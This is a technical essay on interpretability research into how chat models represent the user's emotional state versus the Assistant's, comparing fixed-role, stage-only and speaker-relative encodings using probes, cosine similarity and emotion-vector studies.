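# Whether language models separate their own state from the user's by direction or by processing stage

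## What a chat model has to keep apart, and where it could do so

A chat model is a large language model that a developer has trained to hold conversations. To answer well, it has to keep track of the two main participants, the user and the Assistant (the character whose replies the model writes), who often differ in mood, aims and beliefs. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) gave Anthropic's model Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message from an angry user, who complains that the last answer was useless and a waste of time and asks what the Assistant thinks. The reply begins "I appreciate you being direct with me" and concedes the point. A model that missed the anger would have had no reason to concede, and one that attributed the anger to the Assistant might have replied angrily. So the numbers the model computes while producing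 its reply should represent both the user's anger and the Assistant's calm. The question is whether the model represents them along different directions in those numbers, at different points in the conversation, or through some mixture of both.

"State" here means what the model's activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) encode about a participant at a given moment, such as an emotion, a trait or a belief. The user's state is an estimate, and it can be wrong, for example when someone types angry words as a joke. The Assistant's state is what the activations encode about a character, which *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) strictly distinguishes from the network that produces its lines. When people speak of a model's "own" state, they usually mean the character's. The term does not imply subjective experience. Sofroniew and colleagues write that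 the emotion patterns they found do not imply it either, and Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), a summary for general readers, repeats the caution. A state also need not last, since a pattern can be present at one word and gone at the next.

### How a conversation becomes activations

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. According to Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide for programmers, all models of the usual kind "continue a sequence of tokens", whether or not they were trained for chat. A conversation therefore reaches the model as a single sequence, and something in that sequence has to show who is speaking.

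A chat template is a fixed format that wraps every message in markers showing its role. The common roles are user, assistant and system, which is for instructions that usually come at the start. In the Qwen family of models, each turn consists of a special opening token, the name of the role, the message and a special closing token. Anthropic's researchers print their conversations with the labels "Human" and "Assistant", each followed by a colon. The colon after "Assistant" is a convenient place to measure what the model has computed before replying, because it is the last token before the reply begins.

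According to an older version of Hugging Face's guide *Templates for Chat Models*, language models "do not intrinsically have special handling for roles". The markers supply the role, and a model performs much worse with the wrong ones. Training could still teach a network to treat the two roles very differently, but only through the markers and the text around them. This also lets experimenters test the effect of the markers separately from that of the text. *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026) kept a passage identical to the byte and changed only the role tag around it, so any change in the model's behaviour had to come from the tag.

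Inside the network, each token becomes a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes through a stack of layers. Qwen3-32B, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba, has 64 of them, according to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). At every token position there is a running vector called the residual stream, which each layer reads from and adds to. If $x_t$ is that vector at position $t$ when it enters a layer, then, leaving out some rescaling,

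$$y_t = x_t + \sum_h \mathrm{head}_h(t), \qquad x_t^{\text{next}} = y_t + \mathrm{MLP}(y_t).$$

The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) is a small network that works on each position separately. Only the attention heads move information between positions.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes several consequences of this additive design. Whatever a layer writes stays in the stream unless a later layer cancels it. Since the vector has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones, layers can store different things in different subspaces without interfering with each other. Individual entries need not mean anything, because rotating the whole space and all the matrices with it would leave the model's behavior unchanged. Researchers therefore look for directions (lines in the space along which some feature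 varies) instead of examining the entries one by one. Elhage and colleagues also believed that the stream at one token often has subspaces that hold information about other tokens. If so, the vector at a word in the calm reply could also contain information about the user's anger.

An attention head works with queries, keys and values. Each position computes all three from its residual stream. The head compares the query at position $t$ with the key at every position $s$ up to and including $t$, turns the matches into weights $A_{ts}$ that sum to 1, and adds the weighted values to the stream at $t$:

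$$\mathrm{head}(t) = W_O \sum_{s \le t} A_{ts}\, W_V x_s, \qquad A_{ts} = \operatorname{softmax}_s\!\left(\frac{q_t \cdot k_s}{\sqrt{d}}\right).$$

Here $W_V$ and $W_O$ are learned matrices, and $d$ is the length of the key vectors. In the complaint example, when the model has to choose between an apology and a defence, an attention head could compute a query that matches the key at the user's word "unhelpful", and the value there could bring over information about the user's annoyance. The model can therefore leave that information where it first computed it and fetch it when it is needed to compute a later token, rather than keep it in the reply's residual stream throughout.

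### Position in the text and depth in the network

The sum in that formula stops at $t$, so each position reads only from itself and earlier positions. Each layer applies the same learned matrices at every position. *Decode-Branch Transformers* (Liu, Wang and Zhao, 2026) states both facts in its summary of the standard design. The model therefore has no separate networks for reading and writing, and the same weights process the user's complaint and the Assistant's answer at successive token positions.

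Engineers distinguish two phases when they run a model. In "prefill" the hardware processes all tokens of the prompt in parallel, and in "decode" the model produces the reply one token at a time. To avoid repeating work, the software stores the keys and values of every token so far. *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026) compares this store to a private notebook that grows by one entry per token and that the model rereads in full at every step. The phases differ in their schedule and the resources they use, but the network does the same computation in both, because no position depends on a later one. Feeding in the user's message one token at a time would produce the same activations, up to rounding. The model even predicts the next token at every position inside the user's message, though chat software doesn't use those predictions.

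The two turns do differ in how much earlier text the model can use. Activations at the complaint cannot depend on the words of the reply, which do not exist yet, though they can depend on a prediction of them. Activations at the reply can depend on the whole complaint, and those at any later user message can depend on both. A proposal that a model separates the two states "temporally" can only mean that the user's state is active at positions in the user's message and the Assistant's at positions in the reply. "Processing stage" here likewise means which part of the conversation the model is processing.

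Processing stage here means position in the sequence of tokens, rather than depth, which is the progress of one token's vector from the first layer to the last. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examined both dimensions, using texts in which things are put somewhere, moved or removed. A model could update its picture of the world from token to token, or it could work out the part that matters for a question from layer to layer. The models studied did neither, and instead gathered the relevant information in parallel at the last token, once the question had become clear. A model can evidently answer questions about a changing situation without keeping a running record of it, so we shouldn't assume that a chat model keeps such a record of a conversation.

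One prompt from Sofroniew and colleagues shows changes along both dimensions of the grid. A user reports feeling great after taking the painkiller Tylenol and asks for help getting more. The dose is 1,000 mg in one version and a life-threatening 8,000 mg in the other. At the digit that differs, the early layers show no clear difference in emotional content, but in higher layers the measure for "terrified" rises in the 8,000 mg version. The gap is also strong in the late layers at the colon before the reply.

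The user in this example is cheerful, yet the fear appears on the user's own tokens. Sofroniew and colleagues interpret it as the model's assessment of the situation, not the user's emotion. A token's place in the user's message is therefore evidence about whose state an activation describes, but doesn't prove it.

Comparing positions fairly requires holding the layer fixed. Sofroniew and colleagues mostly use a layer about two-thirds of the way through Claude Sonnet 4.5. *Slot Machines* (Bogdan and Lindsey, 2026) studies how models keep several described people apart. Its main measurements are from layer 45 of 64 in Qwen3-32B, at the full stops that end sentences. The similar relative depths make the two studies easier to compare, though the models and tokens differ.

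### One character among many

The architecture does not give the Assistant a separate place in the model. It is less clear whether training does, because of the order in which the training happens.

In pretraining, the first stage, a model learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of text by many people, including novels, news and forum arguments. Marks and colleagues give the example of a story in which Linda asks her former colleague David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. A good continuation depends on what Linda believes, what David wants, and her not knowing that he wants it. Predicting such text teaches the model to handle several minds in one text, none of which is its own at this stage.

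A pretrained model can already act as a crude assistant by continuing a dialogue that stops where the Assistant should speak. In post-training, developers then adjust the weights to make those continuations more helpful and accurate. Sofroniew and colleagues compare the resulting model to an author writing a character in a novel, and Anthropic compares it to a method actor.

On this account, the Assistant should run on machinery that the model already had for other characters, and the user is another character. Marks and colleagues report some evidence for this. Features found in a pretrained model typically carry over to its post-trained version. Features that respond to sycophantic or sarcastic people in pretraining text make the Assistant behave the same way when researchers inject them into the activations.

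There is a reasonable case for expecting the opposite. Post-training rewards good replies from the Assistant but does not similarly reward good messages from the user, so it could well create representations reserved for the Assistant. *The Assistant Axis* bears on this only indirectly. Its results suggest that post-training steers models toward a particular region in the space of possible personas but "only loosely tethers them to it". That concerns which character the model plays, and a loosely tethered character could still have directions reserved for its state. Sofroniew and colleagues ask directly whether a model represents emotion concepts "in a privileged way" when they belong to the Assistant, which can only be answered by measurement.

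### Four tools

A probe is a simple classifier or vector that researchers use to read a feature from activations. To make one for anger, they can fit a linear classifier to activations from many texts with and without an angry character. Sofroniew and colleagues mostly made their probes without fitting a classifier. For each emotion, they averaged the activations over stories in which a character feels it, then subtracted the average across all the emotions. Projecting a new activation onto the resulting vector gives a score for that emotion at that token. A high score shows that the activation contains information about the emotion, but not that the model uses it.

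Cosine similarity measures how far two such vectors point the same way. The formula is

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\lVert u \rVert\, \lVert v \rVert}.$$

Suppose that, in a toy space of two dimensions, the probe for an angry user is $u=(3,4)$ and the probe for an angry Assistant is $v=(4,3)$. Their dot product is $12+12=24$ and both have length 5, so their cosine is $24/25 = 0.96$, which means they point in nearly the same direction. If the Assistant's probe were $(-4,3)$ instead, the dot product would be $-12+12=0$ and the two would be orthogonal. Real activation spaces have thousands of dimensions, where random directions are usually almost orthogonal. In 5,000 dimensions, the cosine of two random directions is typically about 0.01 or 0.02 in size. A cosine near 1 between separately fitted probes is therefore unlikely to occur by chance, while a cosine near 0 is expected even if the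 directions are unrelated.

In steering, researchers add a vector to a model's activations and observe how its behaviour changes. Sofroniew and colleagues measure the added vector's strength relative to the average length of the residual stream's vector at that layer, so a strength of 0.5 means the added vector is half that length. Researchers also choose which tokens to steer. In one test, the model had to choose between pairs of activities, and the researchers steered only the tokens that named half of the activities. Researchers could similarly add an anger vector only to the user's tokens or only to the reply's.

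Patching copies activations from one run of the model into another. A researcher could run the model on the complaint and on a friendly message of the same length, copy the activation at a chosen token and layer from the complaint run into the friendly run, and check whether the reply becomes apologetic. If it does, that activation carried something that affects the reply. A failure is harder to interpret, because the friendly message's keys and values are still available at every other position, and the model may have retrieved the user's mood from those through attention while writing the reply.

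## Three ways to encode two states

Take the angry user's complaint again, and put anger and calm on a single scale, with +1 for angry and −1 for calm. Let $u$ be the user's state and $a$ the Assistant's, so that here $u=+1$ and $a=-1$. Let $h$ be the part of the residual stream that depends on these two numbers, at one layer and one token position. (The stream also carries the topic, the grammar and much else, which the formulas below ignore.)

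With fixed-role directions, the model has one direction $A$ for the Assistant's state and another, $U$, for the user's, and it uses both on every turn:

$$h = a\,A + u\,U.$$

With stage-only separation, it has a single direction $e$, which stands for whoever's turn it is processing:

$$h = s\,e, \qquad s = \begin{cases} u & \text{on the user's turn} \\ a & \text{on the Assistant's turn.}\end{cases}$$

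With speaker-relative directions, there are two directions again, but $p$ belongs to the present speaker and $q$ to the other participant, whose state is $o$:

$$h = s\,p + o\,q.$$

All these directions have length 1. For now, let $A$ be orthogonal to $U$, and $p$ to $q$. The complaint and the reply then look like this:

| | User's turn | Assistant's turn | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-role | $-A + U$ | $-A + U$ | Nothing |
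| Stage-only | $+e$ | $-e$ | The user's anger disappears and the Assistant's calm takes its place |
| Speaker-relative | $+p - q$ | $-p + q$ | Both signs flip, though neither mood has changed |

Under fixed roles, a researcher who knows $A$ can read the Assistant's mood at any token without checking who is speaking. Reading $p$ does require knowing the speaker, because a positive value means an angry user in one message and an angry Assistant in the next.

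The Assistant hasn't answered yet on the user's turn, so the coefficient $-q$ can only come from an earlier reply or a prediction of the coming one. At the start of a conversation, it may be close to zero whichever arrangement the model uses, because the model has little information to base it on.

On the Assistant's turn, $-A+U$ and $-p+q$ are the same vector written with different letters, so we can't learn much from the reply alone. We can distinguish the two arrangements only by comparing turns.

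### What four probes should find

Sofroniew and colleagues based their test on such a comparison. They used dialogues between a human and an AI assistant, each with their own emotion. For each speaker's tokens, they fitted separate probes for the Assistant's emotion and the user's emotion, giving four kinds of probe.

We can work out what each arrangement predicts for these four. Suppose a researcher makes a probe by subtracting averages, here for the Assistant's state:

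$$w = \mathbb{E}[h \mid a=+1] - \mathbb{E}[h \mid a=-1].$$

Suppose also that $a$ and $u$ vary independently across the conversations. Under speaker-relative directions, activations on Assistant tokens average $p + \bar{u}\,q$ when the Assistant is angry and $-p + \bar{u}\,q$ when it is calm, where $\bar{u}$ is the user's average state. Subtracting the second average from the first cancels the user's part and leaves $w = 2p$. On user tokens, $a$ multiplies $q$ instead, so the difference is $2q$. For the user's state, the difference is $2p$ on user tokens and $2q$ on Assistant tokens.

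Under fixed roles, the Assistant's probe is $2A$ on both kinds of token, and the user's is $2U$ on both. Under stage-only separation, the probe for each participant's state is $2e$ on that participant's own tokens. On the other participant's tokens, $h$ does not depend on that state, so the two averages are equal and a probe cannot detect the state.

| | Fixed-role | Stage-only | Speaker-relative |
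|---|---|---|---|
| Present speaker's state decodable? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Other participant's state decodable? | Yes | No | Yes |
| Cosine: Assistant's state on Assistant tokens, user's state on user tokens | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Cosine: Assistant's state on user tokens, user's state on Assistant tokens | 0 | No probe | 1 |
| Cosine: Assistant's state on Assistant tokens and on user tokens | 1 | No probe | 0 |
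| Cosine: user's state on user tokens and on Assistant tokens | 1 | No probe | 0 |
| Cosine: both states on Assistant tokens | 0 | No probe | 0 |
| Cosine: both states on user tokens | 0 | No probe | 0 |

If roles are fixed, the cosine between the two speakers' states, each measured on that speaker's own turn, should be 0. Under the other two arrangements, it should be 1. Stage-only and speaker-relative encoding differ in whether a probe can read the state of the participant who isn't speaking. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, Sofroniew and colleagues found a pattern close to the speaker-relative column.

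Real measurements won't give exact zeros and ones, and $A$ and $U$ may not be orthogonal. If their cosine is $c$, fixed roles predict a cosine of $c$ both between the two speakers' states, each on its own turn, and between the two states on the same tokens, because both comparisons are between $A$ and $U$. A high value for one and a low value for the other is therefore evidence against fixed roles, whatever the angle between $A$ and $U$.

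Independence matters more. Suppose that angry users tend to meet angry Assistants in the dialogues, with a correlation of $\rho$, and that both moods are equally common. The user's average state is then $\rho$ when the Assistant is angry and $-\rho$ when it is calm, so each fixed-role probe picks up some of the other direction. The cosine between the two own-turn probes becomes

$$\frac{(A+\rho U)\cdot(U+\rho A)}{1+\rho^2} = \frac{2\rho}{1+\rho^2}.$$

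A correlation of 0.5 between the two speakers' emotions is enough to produce a cosine of 0.8 between their measured directions when the true directions are orthogonal. Under stage-only separation, it would also let a probe predict the Assistant's mood from user tokens, using only the user's mood. Sofroniew and colleagues therefore assigned the emotions at random. They concede that the model writing the dialogues may have followed its instructions better when the two emotions made a natural pair.

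If a model's activations don't encode the state a probe is trained to detect, training still produces a vector fitted to noise, and its cosine with almost any other vector will be near 0. Researchers therefore have to check the probe's accuracy on held-out conversations before interpreting the cosine. Comparing the two "other participant" probes also helps, because their cosine should be near 0 if both are fitted to noise and 1 if the directions are speaker-relative.

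Other arrangements are possible. For example, a model could use four unrelated directions, one for each combination of participant and turn, and then every cosine in the table would be 0. A cosine of 1 for the own-turn comparison would rule out fixed roles. Establishing them would take both a cosine of 0 for that comparison and evidence that each participant's direction stays the same from turn to turn.

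With more than one emotion, each letter in the formulas stands for a set of directions. Sofroniew and colleagues used 171 emotions and compared the probes one emotion at a time, for example anger with anger.

### Why "geometric or only temporal" is a false choice

Fixed roles separate the two states purely geometrically, meaning that the states lie along different directions. Stage-only separation is purely temporal, meaning that the states occupy the same directions at different positions in the text. Speaker-relative directions are neither purely geometric nor purely temporal.

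At any one token, $p$ and $q$ separate the present speaker's state from the other participant's by direction. But $p$ alone doesn't identify the user or the Assistant, because the speaker it refers to depends on whose turn it is at that position in the conversation. In the worked example, the user's anger lies along $p$ during the complaint and along $q$ during the reply. Finding two orthogonal directions on the reply's tokens therefore shows that the separation is partly geometric, but doesn't establish that either direction is specific to the Assistant.

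### How a state gets attached to its owner

If a model uses the same direction for each speaker's anger on that speaker's own turns, it must record whose anger it was in some other way. This is a case of the binding problem, which arises whenever a text mentions two things of the same kind. *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?* (Feng and Steinhardt, 2023) uses short texts in which Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob lives in the capital of Thailand. To say which city Bob lives in, a model has to connect Bob with Thailand rather than France, and it can only get that pairing from the prompt.

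Their proposal is that the model adds a tag, called a binding vector, to the activations of both members of a pair. For the $k$-th pair, with $x$ as the name or the country,

$$\Gamma(x,k) = f(x) + b(k).$$

Here $f(x)$ encodes the content and $b(k)$ is a tag for the pair it belongs to. Names and countries have their own versions of $f$ and $b$. To answer a question about Bob, the model selects the country whose tag matches Bob's.

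Feng and Steinhardt tested this on LLaMA-30b by estimating the difference between the two tags, then adding it to one country's activations and subtracting it from the other's. If the formula holds, this should swap the countries' owners without changing the countries themselves. Accuracy on the original pairing fell from at least 99% to at most 3%. When they also swapped the names' tags, which should cancel the first swap, accuracy returned to at least 97%. Random vectors of the same length had no such effect. Altering the position signals as if the activations had traded places in the text also changed little, which suggests that the model matches names to countries mainly by tag rather than by position.

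A chat model could use the same trick. Add a tag $r$ to the stage-only formula, with one value for the user and another for the Assistant:

$$h = s\,e + r.$$

The tag doesn't change any prediction in the table, because all activations from one speaker's turns share it and it cancels when we subtract averages. So the emotion probes can be identical for the two speakers even though the activations encode who is speaking.

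However, the tag only works when the two states are at different tokens. If the model added both tagged states at one token, it would get $(a+u)\,e + r_A + r_U$, where $r_A$ and $r_U$ are the two tags. The first term is zero whether the Assistant is calm and the user angry or the reverse, so the sum doesn't show who is angry. To hold both states at one token, a model needs something like $q$, or a direction that stands for a whole combination, such as "angry user". Bogdan and Lindsey call this second option conjunctive encoding, and fixed-role directions are an instance of it. They studied slots partly because the binding mechanisms known until then accounted for only one entity per token.

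Models probably don't rely on tags alone to find the right owner. In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) gave models longer lists of the form "Pete loves jam, Ann loves pie" and asked who loves pie. They distinguish a positional mechanism (fetch the name from the second clause), a lexical one (fetch the name from the clause that contains "pie") and a reflexive one (follow a direct pointer to "Ann"). Nine models, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, used a mixture of the three. In lists of 20 clauses, the positional mechanism worked well at the beginning and end, but in the middle it accounted for only about 20% of the behaviour of one small model they examined closely. A simulation combining all three mechanisms reached 95% agreement with the models' next-token predictions.

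By analogy, a chat model might find the user's mood by using the order of the messages, the "user" marker or a pointer to the word "useless". The study's tasks were about foods, boxes and the like, so we can't tell from it which of these a model would use for moods. But the study suggests that we shouldn't expect message order alone to be reliable in a long conversation.

### Recall by attention

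None of this requires the user's anger to always be present in the reply's activations, since attention can retrieve it from the complaint when needed. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash, Shapira and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest account of how such recall works. The researchers gave the model short stories in which two characters each fill a container with a drink and may not see what the other does, then asked what one of them believes a container holds.

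In this mechanism, called a lookback, the model copies a piece of reference information, for example that a character is the first one mentioned, to two places. One copy, the address, sits alongside the information to be retrieved, the payload. The other copy, the pointer, sits at the later token where the payload is used. The pointer forms the query and the address forms the key, and because they match, attention brings the payload to the later token.

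One of their experiments on Llama-3-70B-Instruct separates these steps. In one story, the drinks are beer and then coffee, and the correct answer is coffee. In another, the characters appear in the opposite order, the drinks are different, and the correct answer is tea, the first drink mentioned. Prakash and colleagues copied the activation at the last token before the answer from the tea story into the coffee story. When they copied it from a layer beyond 56, the model answered "tea", so the activation already contained the drink. When they copied it from any layer between 34 and 52, the model answered "beer", which is wrong in both stories. At those layers, the activation contained only something like "the first drink", and the model then looked up that drink in the coffee story.

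A probe for "tea" at layer 45 of that token would presumably have failed, even though the model was about to output the word. Likewise, if a probe can't detect the user's anger from the reply, this doesn't show that the model has lost that information.

Recall by attention can accompany any of the three arrangements, and in a sense all of them depend on attention. If the user's anger appears in the reply's activations at all, an attention head has brought it there. Under fixed roles, heads would read $U$ at the complaint and write $U$ at the reply. Under speaker-relative directions they would have to translate, reading $p$ and writing $q$:

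$$W_O W_V\, p \approx q.$$

Bogdan and Lindsey describe such a change in Qwen3-32B, which encodes information about the current entity in a distinct form when it copies that information to the next entity's tokens.

Under stage-only separation, the model keeps no standing copy of the other participant's state and would rely on fetching it. Where the model would put the fetched state is less obvious. If it wrote the user's +1 along $e$, on top of the Assistant's −1, the two would cancel. It would need to use another direction, at least briefly, or fetch something more specific than the mood, such as "an apology is due". Stage-only separation with frequent recall could therefore look a lot like speaker-relative directions. The difference is whether $q$ carries the other participant's state throughout the reply or only at the few tokens where it is needed, and a probe fitted to averages over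 whole turns may not distinguish the two cases.

### Whose turn is it?

So far "the present speaker" has meant the participant named by the chat template's marker. This definition works when people speak for themselves and about themselves, but in conversation they often speak for or about someone else.

Suppose the user writes, 'You told me "no problem, take your time" and then you deleted my file.' Inside the inner quotation marks, the marker still indicates the user, who is angry, but the words are the Assistant's and are calm. If the present speaker is whoever the marker indicates, speaker-relative encoding gives $+p - q$ for the entire message. If it is whoever's voice the words are in, the encoding should switch to $-p + q$ at the opening quotation mark and back at the closing one. Stage-only encoding has the same ambiguity. Fixed-role encoding doesn't switch, but the quotation shows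 how the Assistant sounded earlier, and the formula's single $a$ doesn't distinguish the Assistant's earlier state from its current one.

There is some evidence that the encoding follows the voice. Sofroniew and colleagues repeated their probing with "Person 1" and "Person 2" in place of the human and the AI. In one version, the Assistant tells the whole dialogue as a story at a user's request, so the template's marker indicates the Assistant throughout. The resulting probes were still highly similar to those from ordinary turns, which suggests that the encoding tracks the characters in the story. But each line of such a dialogue starts with a name, which can also serve as a marker. The result may not carry over to a quotation in the middle of an angry sentence, which has no such label.

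Suppose that someone who trains call-centre staff asks the Assistant to play an angry customer. This involves three states: the trainer's, the customer's and that of the Assistant, who is only acting. If we go by the marker, $s$ is the Assistant's calm. If we go by the voice, $s$ is the customer's anger, and a strong reading along $p$ would not be evidence that the Assistant itself is angry. The definition of fixed roles doesn't settle where the customer's anger goes. It might go along $A$, because it occurs in an Assistant turn, along $U$, because a customer is the kind of person who is usually the user, or along some further direction. Proponents of fixed roles have to specify what ties $U$ to the user before they can predict anything here.

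A speaker can also describe a third person's emotion. In "My sister is furious about the delay, but I don't mind", the speaker is calm and the sister is angry, but neither the marker nor the voice changes mid-sentence. Sofroniew and colleagues tested 16 scenarios in which two people have different emotions and a later statement refers back to both. At a word such as "her", the model's representation of that person's emotion was weak in the early layers and grew stronger in later ones, while the representation of the other person's emotion stayed weak. The vectors used in this test came from the team's third-person stories and resemble the present-speaker probes more than the other-speaker probes. Similarly, in Bogdan and Lindsey's main experiment, one user describes eight characters in a row, and what counts as "current" changes with the character although the speaker stays the same.

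It may therefore be more accurate to read $s$ as the state of whoever the text is about at that token. When someone complains about their own bad afternoon, that person is also the speaker, so ordinary dialogues don't distinguish the two readings. Under this reading, the speaker's calm at the word "sister" could be encoded in $q$, or it could be absent at that token and recalled later. A model with fixed directions for the user and the Assistant would still need another method, such as binding vectors, for the sister and anyone else they talk about, because training cannot have reserved a direction for someone who first appears in this conversation.

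## One set of directions read at different points in the conversation

If a model separates its own state from the user's only by stage, a researcher could build an anger probe from texts with no user or Assistant, run it over a chat, and find the user's anger in the complaint and the Assistant's calm in the reply. Sofroniew and colleagues used probes of this kind for most of their work on Claude Sonnet 4.5, and their results are the main evidence for separation by stage.

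### Vectors made from stories

The team started with 171 emotion words, from "afraid" to "worthless". For each word, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 12 one-paragraph stories on each of 100 topics, such as a neighbour's plan to install a fence, for a total of 1,200 stories per word. The team told the model not to use the emotion word or its direct synonyms, so the stories had to convey the feeling through actions, bodily sensations, dialogue, thoughts and circumstances. In one of the "angry" stories, a neighbour's untrimmed tree has made a hole in the narrator's roof, and the narrator stabs at a phone screen to find a lawyer's number.

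The researchers then ran the model over the stories and averaged its residual stream at each layer, starting from the 50th token, by which point the emotion should be apparent. Let $\mu_k$ be the average for emotion $k$ and $\bar\mu$ the average over all the emotions. The emotion vector is

$$v_k = (I - PP^\top)(\mu_k - \bar\mu).$$

Subtracting $\bar\mu$ removes what all the stories have in common, such as being short fiction. The columns of $P$ are the directions along which activations vary most in a separate set of emotionally neutral dialogues, with enough columns to explain half the variance in that set. Multiplying by $I - PP^\top$ removes those directions from the vector. The team added this projection because things unrelated to emotion sometimes affected the scores, though the raw vectors gave the same qualitative results.

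The deletion may also make scores easier to compare across speakers. The neutral dialogues are between a human and an AI assistant, so $P$ could well include directions that distinguish the user's tokens from the Assistant's. If it does, removing them makes a score less likely to jump at the start of the reply merely because the speaker has changed.

On documents unrelated to the stories, each vector responded most strongly to passages that illustrate its emotion. But *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026) showed that such stories can be sorted by emotion using only static word vectors. A static word vector is a fixed list of numbers that summarises which other words a word tends to appear with, and it doesn't change with context. The test used 709 stories about 12 emotions, which a smaller model had written under the same prompt. Barenholtz averaged the word vectors in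 each story, followed the same recipe, and separated each emotion from the other eleven on unseen topics with an AUC of 0.84 to 0.88. (AUC is the probability that a random story with the emotion scores higher than a random story without it, so 0.5 is chance.) This can work without context because stories about grief, for example, share vocabulary even when none of them contains the word "grief".

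So a vector's ability to sort stories doesn't show that it represents a character's state. This objection applies less to the chat experiments. The colon after "Assistant" is the same token with the same static vector in every conversation, so any difference between conversations at that token must come from the model's processing of the context. But attention might only be collecting the emotional tone of the preceding words. The most informative prompts are therefore those whose wording suggests one emotion while the situation, or the likely reply, suggests another.

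### Eight messages and the colon before the reply

In most ordinary prompts, the user's emotion resembles the one we would expect in the reply. If a user writes that their dog died this morning, a high score for "sad" on the message could reflect the user's grief or the condolences the model is about to write. Sofroniew and colleagues therefore wrote eight messages for which they expected the user's emotion to differ from the reply's.

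The complaint about a useless answer is one of them. In the others, the user

- is nervous about AI systems,
- has lost a job after fifteen years,
- has put all their retirement savings into a cryptocurrency that a coworker recommended,
- has had sharp chest pains for weeks but is sure they are nothing,
- plans to drive through the night after more than 24 hours without sleep,
- has to write another boring sales report, or
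- has just learned that honey never spoils.

All eight end with "What do you think?"

The team compared the emotion scores at two tokens: a full stop near the end of the user's message, presumably the one before the closing question, and the colon after "Assistant". The two sets of scores were barely correlated ($r = 0.11$). The score for "loving" rose substantially at the colon in every scenario, whatever the user had expressed. Other emotions carried over only where they suited the reply, so the Assistant shares a user's excitement but responds calmly to criticism.

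A vector that carried the user's emotion through the whole exchange would have given a correlation near 1. Fixed-role directions are harder to rule out, because the story vector might be a mixture of the Assistant's direction $A$ and the user's direction $U$. Suppose the mixture is equal. At the full stop, before the Assistant has much of a state, the score would be roughly $u$, and at the colon it would be $a + u$. If the two states vary equally and have a correlation of $c$ with each other, the scores at the two tokens have a correlation of

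$$\frac{1+c}{\sqrt{2+2c}} = \sqrt{\frac{1+c}{2}}.$$

If the user's and the Assistant's emotions are unrelated, this correlation is 0.71. A correlation of 0.11 would require $c$ to be about −0.98, meaning the Assistant's emotions would be almost the exact opposite of the user's. That fits poorly with a reply that shares the user's delight about honey. A vector almost entirely along $A$ would also give a low correlation, but it would hardly respond to the user's emotions, and these vectors do respond to them.

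Stage-only separation and speaker-relative directions both predict the low correlation, and only a probe for the other participant's emotion could tell them apart.

Sofroniew and colleagues also checked whether emotion scores at the colon predict the emotion of the reply. The model continued each of the eight prompts for 20 tokens, and they averaged the emotion scores over those tokens. Scores at the colon had a correlation of 0.87 with the reply's scores, compared with 0.59 for scores at the user's full stop. They conclude that the colon holds a "prepared" emotion that the model carries into the reply.

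Some of the colon's advantage could come from its position, though. The colon is immediately before the reply, while the closing question and the speaker label separate the full stop from the reply. Scores at the question mark or at the word "Assistant" would help show whether the change happens at the colon or builds up over the last few tokens.

The three correlations are also hard to reconcile. If they all came from the same data points, the scores at the full stop and the colon would together have to explain at least 98% of the variance in the reply's scores, even after allowing for rounding, which would be remarkable for short sampled replies. More likely, the 0.11 comes from a different selection of emotions or points than the other two, in which case we shouldn't treat the three numbers as one set of measurements.

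If the same vectors take clearly different values in the message and at the start of the reply, they don't carry one participant's emotion unchanged through a conversation. Eight messages are enough to show this, but too few to estimate the size of the effect precisely. Scores for related emotions rise and fall together, so a pessimistic calculation counts only the messages as independent observations. On that basis, the 95% interval around 0.11 runs from about −0.64 to 0.76. The interval around 0.87 runs from 0.43 to 0.98 and overlaps heavily with the one around 0.59.

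The researchers also chose the messages so that the two emotions would differ, so the correlation in ordinary conversations is probably higher than 0.11. Each test consists of one message and the start of one reply, so it can't show what happens to the user's anger by the third or fourth turn.

Longer transcripts suggest the same thing, but the team selected them for strong activations, so they are better treated as illustrations than as measurements. In one, a user writes a message full of exclamation marks about how exciting it is to talk to an AI. The "happy" vector is active in both the message and the warm reply, while the "calm" vector is essentially inactive in the message but active in the reply and at the colon just before it. In another, a user asks for a review of a contract that they forgot to attach. The "surprised" vector is barely active during the request and rises sharply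 while the Assistant reasons about it, at phrases such as "I don't see" and "There's no file".

### Fear in a cheerful message

The user's turn is hard to interpret because these vectors don't simply follow the speaker's feelings. In the Tylenol prompt, "terrified" rises on the user's own tokens even though the user is cheerful. Word associations are unlikely to explain this, because the safe and dangerous versions differ by a single digit, and the digit 8 isn't frightening on its own.

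In the stage-only formula, the coefficient on the user's turn is the user's state $u$. Here $u$ is happy, so the formula wrongly predicts no rise in fear, and we have to change either the formula or our interpretation of the coefficient. Sofroniew and colleagues change the interpretation. They describe the vectors as tracking the "operative" emotion at each token, the one that matters most for processing the present context and predicting the text to come. This is usually the speaker's emotion, since it shapes the speaker's next words, but in an overdose the danger matters more.

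The fear could belong to no one in particular, as when a film's narration makes a scene frightening although the character in it is cheerful. It could also be an early form of the Assistant's alarm, which the model starts to compute before the user's turn ends. The large gap at the colon fits the second reading but doesn't establish it, since an assessment of the situation would also be useful there. Either way, the boundary between the turns is less sharp than "separation by stage" suggests.

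The layer matters as well as the token. The gap in the Tylenol prompt appears only in the later layers, and the team found related patterns in two other comparisons.

In one comparison, a user who has been married for ten years says that things have been "really hard" or "really good" lately, then announces a big anniversary party in identical words. The early layers show the largest difference in the "happy" score at "hard" or "good", and almost none over the identical words about the party. The late layers still show a difference over those words, which peaks at "throwing" and continues at a lower level through the rest of the sentence. At the colon, this difference becomes very large, presumably because the reply should congratulate the happy couple but be more tactful with the struggling one.

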